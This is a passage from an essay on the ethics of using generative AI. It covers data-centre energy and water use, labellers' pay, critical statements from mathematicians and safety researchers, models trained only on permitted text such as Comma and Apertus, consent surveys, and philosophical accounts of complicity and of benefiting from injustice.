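Companies make much larger decisions about energy, such as how many data centres to build, where to put them, and how to power and cool them. Brennan's letter describes Amazon data centres in eastern Oregon that use water already polluted with fertiliser. When the water evaporates off the hot equipment, the nitrates stay behind, making the remaining water more dangerous. Amazon, unlike a chatbot user, could treat the water or cool the equipment differently. But its data centres also do much work unrelated to generative AI, and the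 fertiliser came from farms, so the complaint is more about how Amazon runs its data centres than about language models.

Training also uses energy, and running a model at home doesn't undo that. But Meta used the electricity to train Llama before anyone could download it, and another download requires no more training. With a closed service, the provider's computers have to run the model for every request. If everyone checked for typos with a model on their own laptop instead, the companies would need slightly fewer data centres, though they might well build them anyway.

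### The people who label the data

The best-documented complaint against the companies is probably about working conditions in data labelling. Labellers sort pictures, mark up text and rate a model's answers so that developers can train and test it. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025) describes workers who annotate thousands of crime-scene images so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports. "You have to spend your whole day looking at dead bodies," said Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, who added that the workers got no mental health support.

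Some of the most recent figures on pay also come from Kenya. *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey that WageIndicator ran with the Data Labelers Association, which has 1,100 members. In the month before the survey, men earned an average of about 26,100 shillings (roughly $200) from their main employer or platform, and women about 21,850 (roughly $170). Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned what WageIndicator estimated they needed to cover their living and working costs. Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work that month.

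Only 57 people chose to respond, just after Meta had ended its contract with Sama, a labelling company in Nairobi, and more than 1,000 people had lost their jobs. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond, and nine in ten respondents were worried about their future.

Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford project that scores employers, gave Sama 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Sama paid on time and above the legal minimum. In August 2025 it raised its lowest salary in Kenya to about $238 a month, but its calculation of a living wage left out the cost of feeding workers' dependents. Employees with several years of service still had no permanent contracts. Some workers had not been paid for compulsory meetings or for redoing tasks until Fairwork raised the matter and Sama changed its policy.

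Fairwork's evidence is limited too, because the 32 workers it interviewed weren't a representative sample and Sama didn't let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff. Fairwork also withholds a point whenever it can't confirm good practice, so a low score doesn't prove that conditions are bad in every respect. But Sama agreed to take part, which may mean that other labelling companies are worse.

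Low pay also occurs in rich countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, usually unpaid. The union has an interest in finding poor conditions, but the wage figures are plausible for this kind of contract work.

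AI companies can reply that they don't employ these people. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive Big Tech should be held accountable* reports that the Dutch research organisation SOMO found at least 30 data-work suppliers serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Large technology companies don't usually name their suppliers. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* points out that subcontracting leaves many workers with no clear way to complain. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, reports that many workers in parts of Asia and Africa don't have written terms of employment.

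Subcontracting is a weak excuse for low pay, because the companies chose to subcontract. Joan Kinyua, the president of the Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator that people who work directly with Meta tend to be well paid, while wages for outsourced work are extremely low. If she is right, Meta could pay labellers decently and still get its labels.

In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe against Scale AI over identity checks and screen monitoring of the freelancers it hires to train models through its Outlier platform. Scale AI replied that it discloses these practices and that workers agree to them, and no regulator has yet found that the company broke the law, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

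All of this is company conduct, since a developer could double its labellers' wages and end up with the same model. But offline users may not be able to ignore it. Labellers probably worked on the model before Doctorow downloaded it, and his copy finds typos partly because of them. He gives little or no support to the company that underpaid them, but he benefits from their work as much as a subscriber does. People who say that the wrong lies in the companies usually object to supporting them, and their view excuses offline users only if benefiting from underpaid work isn't also wrong.

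### Complaints that have nothing to do with training data

Consent and labelling both concern how companies make models. Two public statements from late 2026 raise objections that would still apply if every author had consented to the training and every labeller were well paid.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration about AI companies. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems, according to Howlett (2026) in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The declaration, published by Tao (2026) in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

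They objected to what the companies were doing with this ability. 정's *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (2026), a Korean news report, quotes the medallists' argument that using mathematical problems as benchmarks harms the subject, because solving a problem is only a means to understanding. They warned that companies that turn out true and false statements ever faster may destroy the conditions in which new ideas grow. Within a week the declaration had over 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

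One of the two responses came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the objections would seem less convincing over time. Mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and they already accept some proofs too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen thinks that it may take many mathematicians working together to make sense of what an AI system produces, and that this isn't necessarily bad. He may be right about the future of mathematics, but his employer is one of the companies that would gain most if he is.

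The dispute is over how companies behave. A mathematician who uses an offline model to check her algebra isn't treating mathematics as a benchmark. The boundary is less clear for people who run hundreds of open problems through a model and publish whatever comes out, because they aren't companies but do some of the damage that the medallists feared. The mathematician Sang-il Oum, quoted in the Korean report, complained of papers by people who don't understand the results they are publishing.

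The second statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, is about Anthropic alone. The Center for AI Safety released it on 18 November, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. The signatories point out that Anthropic is racing its rivals to build AI that improves itself, although it has warned that people might lose control of such AI or that it might leave too much power in a few hands. They accuse the company of advertising its concern for safety while weakening its pledges and lobbying in its own interest. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, and the statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

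The statement doesn't mention books, artists or copyright. One signatory, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for anyone to download, so he presumably doesn't think generative models are wrong in themselves. If Anthropic had licensed every book it used, the signatories would have had the same complaint.

However, this complaint is harder to reconcile with a defence of open weights than the others are. The signatories fear what a future model might do as well as what Anthropic is doing now. Giving everybody a copy of a powerful model is unlikely to reassure someone who worries that it could escape control. A model that finds missing full stops doesn't pose that danger, but suggesting that people run models themselves doesn't address safety concerns in general.

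Another complaint about the companies' conduct concerns military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications but gradually reversed their bans between 2024 and 2026. A pacifist could object to this regardless of what data the companies had trained their models on.

### Open-weight models come from companies too

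Training a good model costs so much that most of the popular open-weight ones come from large companies or well-funded startups, including Meta, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. A local model is therefore usually a product of the industry, though Doctorow and Bowman both treat it as outside the industry.

Some of these companies do badly by the critics' own standards. The same Future of Life Institute report gave three companies failing grades for safety, and two of them, DeepSeek and Mistral, are known for their open weights. Mistral, which came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the report penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls, and that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. This is a fair point about power, and Bowman might agree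 with it, but it doesn't show that Mistral itself behaves well.

Choosing a Chinese model doesn't avoid the complaint about labelling either. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* reports that Chinese subcontractors in Kenya attract much less scrutiny than the American companies' suppliers.

A company may also gain when people use a model it gave away. Programmers write tools for a popular free model, and its maker can use those tools. A good free model makes it harder for rivals to charge for theirs, and high download figures may impress investors in the same way as the usage figures in Bowman's addendum. Meta has little reason to care whether one woman uses its model on her laptop, but these benefits give it a reason to want millions of users like her.

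Doctorow's talk of seizing technology is misleading when applied to a download. Samba's programmers wrote their own version of software that Microsoft wanted to keep to itself. Meta offers Llama to the public on terms it wrote, because it expects to benefit, and anyone who downloads the model is accepting that offer. Some of Hong's suggestions come closer to seizure, such as making companies release models they would rather keep or building new ones with public money.

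The program that runs the model can raise the same problem. Brennan points out that Ollama is made by a venture-backed company and relies heavily on llama.cpp, a free program written by other people. Brennan says that for more than a year Ollama left out the copyright notices that llama.cpp's licence requires, and that it contributed few improvements in return. Doctorow could quickly answer this complaint by switching to llama.cpp, but he would still be running a model that somebody else had paid to train.

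These points weaken the defence of offline use but don't defeat it. A subscriber gives the provider money, text and usage data, while an offline user gives it at most a download and a tiny boost to the model's popularity, and may be one fewer customer for the closed services. Bowman also objected that anyone who wants a useful model has to get it from the industry, which gives the industry power over them. Someone with a working copy on her own laptop depends less on the industry, since no company can raise the price or close her account.

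### Paying and promoting

On this view, the most suspect things a person can do are to pay a badly behaved company and to help it grow. A manager who makes a whole department use a chatbot probably does more for its provider than an employee who asks it a question. A journalist who repeats a company's predictions without checking them may do more than either. An ordinary subscription also supports the company, though it is unclear whether it makes any real difference.

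Training data matters much less. A paid service trained entirely on licensed books is still suspect if its provider underpays labellers or pollutes a town's water. The objection wouldn't apply to a university that trained a model on novels without asking the novelists, as long as it treated its workers decently and didn't use the model to gain power over people.

The woman who checks her essay offline does almost nothing wrong, even if her model came from Meta. Telling other people about it is a little more doubtful. Doctorow's typo checking sent no money or data to anyone, but his post about it recommended a venture-backed company's product by name. On Bowman's argument, the post needs more defending than the typo checking. Doctorow has a defence, since he also called AI an economic bubble and a grift in the same post, which is unfavourable publicity for the industry.

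## Whether the objection survives when the training data is licensed

Critics of generative AI often give several reasons at once, so it is hard to tell which matter most to them. One way to find out is to change only the training data. Suppose someone who uses Llama to check her essay for typos switches to a model of the same size and design, whose developer had permission to use every work in its training data. If a critic objected to Llama but doesn't object to the new model, the objection depended on the data. If the critic still objects, they must object at least partly to the model, the company or any use of AI for writing.

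Silk (2025), in *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art*, asks people who think AI can't produce art because it steals whether they would say the same of a model trained only on public-domain pictures, or of an artist who trained a model only on her own pictures. The question applies just as well to ethical objections, and it no longer has to be hypothetical, because researchers have built language models of roughly this kind.

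### Models trained on permitted works

The best-documented attempt is the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, accepted a work only if it was in the public domain or its owner had given everyone permission to use, change and share it for any purpose. This rule allows works under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which requires only credit, but excludes works under licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. The collection includes scientific papers, computer code, American patents, debates from the British parliament, books published before 1929 and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. It presumably has very few recent novels, since novelists seldom release them on such terms.

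The researchers then ran a test close to the one described above. They trained identical small models on equal amounts of text from different collections and gave each seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on the Common Pile averaged 40.8%. The one trained on the Pile, an older collection, averaged 39.6%, even though the Pile included the pirated Books3. (The Pile's publishers later took it offline, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).) The best result, 43.7%, came from FineWeb, a collection of carefully filtered web pages whose owners mostly hadn't given permission.

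So Books3 didn't put the Pile ahead, but ordinary web pages seem quite valuable. The Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport, and the model trained on it did worst on questions about everyday situations. However, none of these tests measured the quality of a model's prose, which Anthropic wanted books to improve.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The table compares them with Meta's models of the same size and with Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The average covers eleven tests, including the three shown.

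| Model | Training text | Average | Academic knowledge | Everyday situations | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion tokens, permitted | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion tokens, unlicensed | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion tokens, permitted | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion tokens, unlicensed | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
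| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion tokens, unlicensed | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

With the same amount of training, using only permitted text lowered performance very little overall. Comma was slightly ahead of the Llama models that Meta trained partly on Books3. Qwen3 is far ahead of both, but its developers used up to 36 times as much text. The Comma team couldn't have matched that, because they had about 1.8 terabytes after cleaning and had to repeat many sources six times to reach a trillion tokens. The supply of permitted text is growing, since people created about half of the Common Pile after 2020, but it is still small compared with the whole web.

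Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, is more multilingual. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Common Corpus* as about two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, with at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages. They trained two small models on it and found them comparable to others of their size. In Kandpal and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on it scored only 37.6%, though the tests were in English and much of Common Corpus isn't.

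The successors from 2026 are modest. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained on the Common Pile. It beat other open models of about its size but trailed both Comma and models trained on unlicensed text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection with even stricter licence rules, intended for a Dutch language model. Neither project comes close to the leading commercial models. Even the better of the two Comma models was about 14 points behind Qwen3 8B, a small model by 2025 standards, and the best models of late 2026 are much further ahead.

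These results partly answer the claim that nobody can build a capable model without overriding people's refusal. Permitted text is enough to train a model about as good as Llama was in 2023, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a leading model in 2026. The woman with the laptop needs a much less capable model than that. However, Comma's makers trained it to continue text rather than follow instructions, so somebody would have to train it further before she could ask it to find typos.

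### Apertus and the absence of refusal

A Swiss model, Apertus, would be easier for her to use. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in 2025 with either 8 billion or 70 billion weights, including versions that follow instructions. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,800 languages. In *Apertus* (2025), Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues describe it as the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests, and better than some models whose makers published only the weights.

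Its developers got so much more text than the Comma team because they used a weaker rule. They included web pages unless the site's owner had opted out of AI crawling in the robots.txt file. They also applied the opt-outs they found in January 2025 to copies of the same sites from earlier years, so an owner who opted out in 2024 could get her pages removed from a 2019 copy. This is more considerate than what most developers do, but it shows only that the owner hadn't opted out through robots.txt by January 2025.

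Many owners refuse by means other than robots.txt. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that websites' terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of the web collection C4, whereas only 5% is fully blocked. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* notes that European law lets owners opt out by other machine-readable means, so the corpus takes only openly licensed material from Common Crawl. A novelist also doesn't control the robots.txt file of a site where somebody else has posted an extract. ALCS, a British society that collects royalties for writers, calls the existing ways of opting out unfit for purpose because they attach to a web address or a file, and people often separate a work from both.

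Apertus is therefore not a licensed-data model in the sense used here, though it is easily mistaken for one. People who think developers must ask for permission will object to it for the same reason they object to Llama, while those who think developers need only respect a refusal may find it acceptable or nearly so. The developers did address another complaint, that a model contains copies of people's works. Their training method leaves some tokens out when calculating the model's prediction error, so the model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. They report that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of text that appeared 128 times in training.

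The word "open" is even less informative. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents Soofi S, a German model that meets a recognised definition of open-source AI, but its developers trained it mostly on existing web collections. Commercially licensed text made up just 1.3% of the first phase of training. Only that text kept Soofi S from meeting a stricter standard for open data, because the developers couldn't republish it.

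### What counts as permission

Even a developer who wants to use only permitted works has to rely on licence labels that other people attached. Kandpal and colleagues warn of "license laundering", in which somebody reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. They therefore left out several popular sources, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers that supplied much of the science in Common Corpus.

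A licence can also cover less than it appears to. Dolma, a large collection of training text, has an open licence, but according to Kandpal and colleagues the licence applies to the collection and not to the documents in it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) nonetheless cites Olmo, which was trained on Dolma, as an example of a model built on ethically collected data. If researchers who study public attitudes to consent can overlook this distinction, ordinary users can hardly be expected to notice it.

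Two smaller projects from October 2026 show how such problems get passed along:

- *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model. One of the collections its developers used carries a licence that allows commercial use, but it is a translation of an English collection whose licence forbids it. The developers disclosed this and argued that a model isn't a copy of the data, while admitting that the law is unsettled.
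- *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a medical model. Its developer checked the licence of every article used in the last stage of training. But the model started out as a version of Qwen3, and Alibaba's licence for Qwen3 lets people use the weights without telling them whether anyone agreed to the training.

Consent is harder to judge when a licence predates language models. People who answer programming questions on the Stack Exchange websites license their answers for reuse in any medium, "whether now known or hereafter devised". Someone who posted an answer in 2012 agreed to those words but could hardly have been thinking of language models, as Kandpal and colleagues more or less concede. Her licence is better evidence of consent than a picture posted on the open web, because she knowingly gave up control over future uses, but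 it is weaker than asking her. She also asked for credit, and nobody yet knows how to trace a model's answer back to the texts that influenced it. The licences on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia's family of websites also require people to share adapted versions on the same terms. These sites supplied over a fifth of Comma's training text. The makers of the Dutch collection excluded works with this requirement, in case a model counts as an adaptation.

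Developers can also get around the need for permission by using synthetic data, which is text or pictures generated by another model. A model trained on pirated books can generate a million pages, and a developer can train a new model on those pages without using the books themselves. This resembles the data laundering that Andy Baio described, with a model in place of the university. Kandpal and colleagues avoided all such text. The developers of Agaram tried to keep out text from the leading commercial models, but an audit found two places where it had got in.

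Firefly, the image generator that the software company Adobe launched in 2023, ran into problems with both old licence terms and AI-generated training data. Adobe advertised it as safe for commercial use because it was trained on openly licensed and public-domain pictures and on Adobe Stock, the company's library of images for sale. Photographers and illustrators had supplied the stock images under terms that let Adobe use them to develop its products, and many had accepted those terms before image generators existed. Adobe paid them a bonus but didn't let them opt out. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney, because Adobe Stock accepts such pictures. Adobe had a contract with its contributors and Midjourney had none with the artists whose work it used, but an illustrator who objects that nobody asked her has much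 the same complaint against both companies.

Buyers who can't check all this themselves could look for a certificate. Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from Stability AI over its view that training is fair use, founded the nonprofit Fairly Trained in January 2024. It certifies a model if the developer owns the training data, has a contract with someone who holds the rights, or uses works that are openly licensed or in the public domain worldwide. A developer who relies on fair use can't qualify. The first language model to be certified was KL3M, whose makers trained it almost entirely on government documents. KL3M's data did worst in Kandpal and colleagues' comparison, at 36.2%, so strict limits on training data can reduce a model's performance.

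The certificate covers only the data, not how much the company pays its labellers or whether its product will put illustrators out of work. It requires a valid contract, but a contributor may have signed that contract long before she knew what she was agreeing to.

### The Society of Authors and its charter

A public dispute among British writers tested these distinctions in October 2026. On 14 October the Society of Authors, a trade union, launched an international charter for publishers, agents and other organisations. In *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter*, Davis (2026) called it a "small step" towards defining responsible AI in the creative industries.

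Organisations that signed the Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* promised to assess the risks of using generative AI, publish a policy on it, and get creators' consent before training a model on their work. They also promised to prefer developers who license their training data, "where viable alternatives exist". The charter acknowledged that the use of works without permission was a serious problem, along with lost jobs, a diluted market and environmental damage, and suggested that truly ethical AI would be possible once these problems were corrected.

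Many writers were furious. The next day the society's chief executive, Ganley (2026), apologised in *CEO Blog* for failing to explain that the charter was meant to bring publishers' hidden use of AI into the open. Ganley also wrote that there could "never be any truly ethical use" of generative AI because companies had trained language models on copyright works without permission or payment, and because the technology harms the environment and disempowered communities.

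The novelist K. J. Charles, in *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*, agreed with all of that but pointed out that the charter contradicted it. By setting standards for ethical use, the society had conceded that ethical use was possible. Charles also objected that the charter had no inspections or penalties, so a publisher could sign it, display its ethical credentials and keep sacking copy editors. Charles thought it absurd to expect any publisher to read the charter and decide to invest in a model "with a fully paid-for training set".

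Davis (2026) announced in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* that the society had withdrawn from its own charter on 21 October to allow time to consult its members. In its *AI Charter feedback form*, the society asked members, among other things, whether to drop the word "ethical" from the title.

Charles was right about the contradiction. Ganley's first reason describes how companies trained most existing models, and it doesn't apply to Comma. It can't support the word "never" unless nobody will ever train a useful model with permission. If "never" is right, the other two reasons, about energy and who gets hurt, have to justify it. Both would apply even to a model trained entirely on licensed novels.

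Charles's own objection was mostly of this kind too. If a publisher replaces four copy editors with a model, they lose their jobs whether or not its training data was licensed. The same is true of audiobook narrators, ghostwriters and translators, who are already losing work to AI, according to a talk by the researcher Clementine Collett reported by CSaP, a policy centre at Cambridge. Licensing might even make things worse for them, because a publisher can use a licensed model with a clear conscience and less fear of being sued.

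### Surveys about consent

Surveys show that most people, especially authors, want developers to ask before using copyrighted work. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* reports that only 4% of the public favoured letting developers use copyrighted material without consent, compared with 31% of people who work on AI and language technology. Of the 13,500 ALCS members who responded to its survey, 91% said that developers should ask their permission. Among those who knew that someone had trained AI on their work, 7% had given permission.

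These figures are strong evidence that people object to unlicensed training, but much weaker evidence about what they would think of licensed training. Someone who wants to be asked might plan to agree for a reasonable fee, or might want the chance to refuse. A better study would describe the same model to two groups, tell only one that the authors had agreed to the training, and compare the groups' approval rates. It could vary payment in the same way to see whether consent or money mattered more.

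In the closest recent experiment, reported in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles held an AI art competition with 432 participants and asked who should count as the author of each picture and hold the rights to it. Participants favoured the user who wrote the prompt and the artists whose work was in the training data, well ahead of the company that developed the model. They seem to think those artists have a continuing stake in the model's output. If so, a single payment for training may not satisfy the participants, even if every artist accepted it. But the experiment didn't test whether the artists' consent changed people's answers, so this is a guess.

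An older survey suggests that consent alone would not win over many novelists. Lamb, Brown and Grossman (2024), in *Precarity and Solidarity*, surveyed 137 fiction writers in May 2024 and analysed the written answers of 16 who were both queer and disabled. These writers thought it wrong to train AI on copyrighted works without authorisation. They also thought AI did not help with what they wanted to do and endangered an industry in which they already earned very little. A licence would address only the first of these complaints.

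### People with more than one objection

A critic who objects both to the pirated books in Llama and to Meta will still object if the books are replaced with licensed ones. This doesn't show that she never really cared about the books, as an AI developer might conclude. Someone who avoids pork for religious reasons and also dislikes the taste will refuse it however well it is cooked, and her religion is no less sincere for that. An article from the Fabian Society, a British think tank, describes the piracy, the training and the imitation of authors' styles as a "triple blow", and an author can reasonably object to all three.

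To separate such objections, it helps to vary the company as well as the data. Existing models supply rough examples of each combination.

| | Works used with permission | Works used without asking |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells it | Firefly, if its old contracts count | Claude |
| Researchers give it away | Comma | Apertus |

A critic who accepts Comma but rejects the other three models objects both to training without permission and to the companies, and either objection is enough for her to reject a model. A critic who accepts Comma and Firefly objects to the lack of permission, while one who accepts Comma and Apertus objects to the companies.

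Another critic might reject only Claude. This is reasonable if she objects to exploitation, because her complaint is that a company profits from work it took without asking. That complaint goes away if the company gets permission or if nobody profits. So an objection that disappears once a developer licenses the data wasn't necessarily about the data alone.

Comparing a licensed-data model with an unlicensed one never fully isolates the objection to the data, because changing the data also changes the model. Comma performs worse than Llama on knowledge of everyday life and is far weaker than Claude. An illustrator or novelist may tolerate a licensed-data model partly because it is too weak to compete with her, and may reconsider once a company licenses enough work to build a good one. The June 2026 deal between Getty and OpenAI is a step toward such a model.

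The woman with the laptop could get someone to turn Comma into a typo checker and run it offline. A critic who still objected couldn't be complaining about pirated books or money going to Meta. The critic might object that training used electricity, which it did whether or not the authors agreed to the use of their work, that every writer who uses AI makes AI seem more normal to publishers like the ones Charles described, or that writers should find their own typos.

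## How a maker's wrong can become a user's wrong

Suppose that Meta wronged Andrea Bartz when it trained the first version of Llama on a pirated copy of *The Lost Night*. The woman with the laptop took no part in that training; she downloaded the finished model later and used it to find typos. Anyone who wants to blame her needs a principle that makes her partly responsible for Meta's wrong.

A maker's wrong could become a user's wrong in at least five ways. The table gives the condition for each and shows how it applies to the paid service and to the offline model trained on pirated books. A licensed-data model involves no wrong against authors that could pass to its users, though its maker may have wronged others, for example by underpaying labellers.

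| Principle | When it applies | Paid closed service | Offline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing | The user helps a wrong to happen | Perhaps, if fees fund the next model | Hardly at all |
| Joining in | The user means to do her part in a shared project | Not through ordinary use | Not through ordinary use |
| Benefiting | The user gains from an injustice that nobody has put right | Probably, though she owes little | Probably, though she owes little |
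| Receiving stolen goods | The user knowingly takes something that belongs to the victim | Only if an answer copies a work | Only if the weights contain a work |
| Endorsing | The user approves of the wrong or treats it as her own | Depends on her attitude | Depends on her attitude |

### Helping with something that is already over

The most familiar principle is that people share responsibility for wrongs they help bring about. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong, one that helps cause it or at least might have. They suggest that pardoning a wrong wholly in the past may not count as complicity, because the pardon plays no part in causing it.

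*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, turns their theory into a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether someone acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew the act was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but has no responsibility for it, and therefore no blame. How much someone contributes depends on factors such as how essential the help was and how close it was to the wrong.

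The woman with the laptop acted voluntarily, and she may have read all about Books3. But her contribution to the training is zero, because Meta had finished before she arrived. The second half of the formula doesn't catch her either, since she wanted correct punctuation and Meta wanted a competitive model. (Taken literally, that half would blame someone who shared the wrongdoer's purpose and did nothing at all, but the summary also states that people who contributed nothing aren't complicit.)

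This is the timing problem. It counts against blaming a paying subscriber as much as an offline user, because neither can contribute to a wrong that has already been done. Lending a burglar a ladder the day after the burglary doesn't help him commit it. There are three main replies.

One way a maker's wrong can become a user's is that the user rewards it. A burglar steals silver because he expects somebody to buy it, so buyers as a group help to cause burglaries, even though each buys only after the theft. Anthropic likewise pirated books in the hope of having customers one day, but the absence of any one subscriber wouldn't have changed that hope. This argument is stronger against someone who orders in advance, such as a firm that contracts for a model before the developer trains it.

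Another reply is that users encourage the next wrong. AI companies keep training new models, so this month's subscription may help to pay for next year's training. The summary of Lepora and Goodin's book describes a similar case, in which criminals learn that a witness won't report them and commit another crime. The witness's silence contributes to the second crime, though not to the first. This reply solves the timing problem only if the next training is also wrong. Anthropic switched to buying and scanning books in 2024, so someone who objects only to piracy can't easily say that a Claude subscription pays for more of it, though someone who objects to training without consent can still make that argument. Whether a single subscription has any such effect is a separate question.

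The last reply is that use keeps victims from getting redress. Writers' claims over the training remain unresolved after it ends. DataEthics' *We Are All Complicit In Digital Theft of Copyright* (2024) alleges that Microsoft was trying to get as many people as possible to use Copilot, its AI assistant, before courts settled the lawsuits. The article gives no evidence of Microsoft's motive, but the tactic would make sense because a judge may well hesitate to shut down a service that many offices rely on. An offline user adds little to this pressure, though she has one more copy of the model that nobody can take back.

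All three replies shift the complaint from the past training to something still going on. They have some force against subscribers but very little against the woman with the laptop.

### Joining in

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thought that people can share responsibility for a wrong without making any difference to it. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and no single crewman noticeably affected the result. Kutz held each of them accountable anyway, because each intended to do his part in a joint attack.

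*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) illustrates this kind of intention with Kutz's example of a picnic. One friend buys wine and another buys cheese, and each purchase makes sense only as part of the picnic they are planning together. Kutz applied the idea to people who would rather not think about the common goal, such as Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She can tell herself that she only works in the lab, but Kutz argued that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

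Pauer-Studer thinks this depends too much on psychology, since some people are very good at separating their jobs from their consciences. A better test, she argues, is whether someone's claim to be blameless is consistent with the rules and aims of the institution they work for.

Both versions concern members of an organisation, and customers aren't members. Someone who buys a sandwich hasn't joined in running the café, even if she knows that it will spend her money on more bread. A person who asks Claude to find typos is in much the same position. Some users go further. They rate a model's answers so that the company can improve it, or they build on Llama and publish the result, and they can fairly be said to take part in making models. But even they can't join the training of a model that already exists, so Kutz's principle doesn't solve the timing problem, although it removes the need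 to make a difference.

### Benefiting from an injustice

According to Duus-Otterström (2017), many philosophers accept that people can owe something to the victims of an injustice merely for having benefited from it. This view avoids the timing problem, since people can benefit from injustices that happened before they were born.

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt defends the idea with an example. Your neighbour pays £500 to have his drive resurfaced, but an enemy of his switches the instructions and the workmen resurface yours. You would have paid £200 for the work, but not £500. If the enemy can't or won't compensate your neighbour, Butt thinks you may owe him £200, which would leave you no worse off than before. Although you did nothing wrong, Butt argues that refusing to pay would undermine your condemnation of the trick.

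In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens think that people who benefit from a wrong owe its victim something only if keeping the benefit prolongs the victim's wrongful loss. Two people who meet while fleeing a terrorist bomb and later found a lucrative business don't owe their profits to the injured. Beneficiaries can prolong a loss by keeping something to which the victim has a claim, or by keeping what they gained from a practice that violates the victim's claims, as men do when they win promotion at a law firm that holds women back. In both cases the obligation lasts only until someone meets the victim's claim.

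The woman's typo checker is most like the second kind. If developers ought to ask authors for permission, the industry violates authors' claims by routinely not asking, and her model is a product of that practice. She is also less innocent than the person with the new driveway, because she chose to download the model. Robert Fullinwider, the philosopher who invented the driveway story to show that beneficiaries owe nothing, conceded that people who benefit knowingly and voluntarily might have to bear some of the cost.

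But she can't owe much. Suppose the typo checker is worth $50 a year to her and, very generously, that all of its value comes from the 196,640 books in Books3. Even if she owed the full $50, an equal split would give each book's author about a fortieth of a cent a year.

Even this depends on which wrong she benefited from. If the wrong was piracy, she gained almost nothing by Butt's standard, which compares a beneficiary's position with what it would have been without the wrong. Meta could have bought the same books, and she would have the same model. Barry and Wiens are stricter. If somebody else's bribe wins a firm a government contract, they don't think the firm can dismiss its rivals' complaints just because it would have won anyway. If the wrong was training without permission, the fairest comparison is with a model like Comma, and she gained whatever Llama does for her that Comma couldn't.

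Anwander (2005) doubts that people have a duty not to benefit from injustice. Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* summarises an argument by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen that the usual reasons for this duty have implausible implications. If keeping a tainted benefit undermines your condemnation of the wrong, a victim who declines to take the benefit back would seem to undermine hers, yet nobody thinks that victims have to accept it. The argument is clever but not decisive, because a victim is entitled to waive her own claim, whereas a beneficiary who keeps the benefit waives that claim for her.

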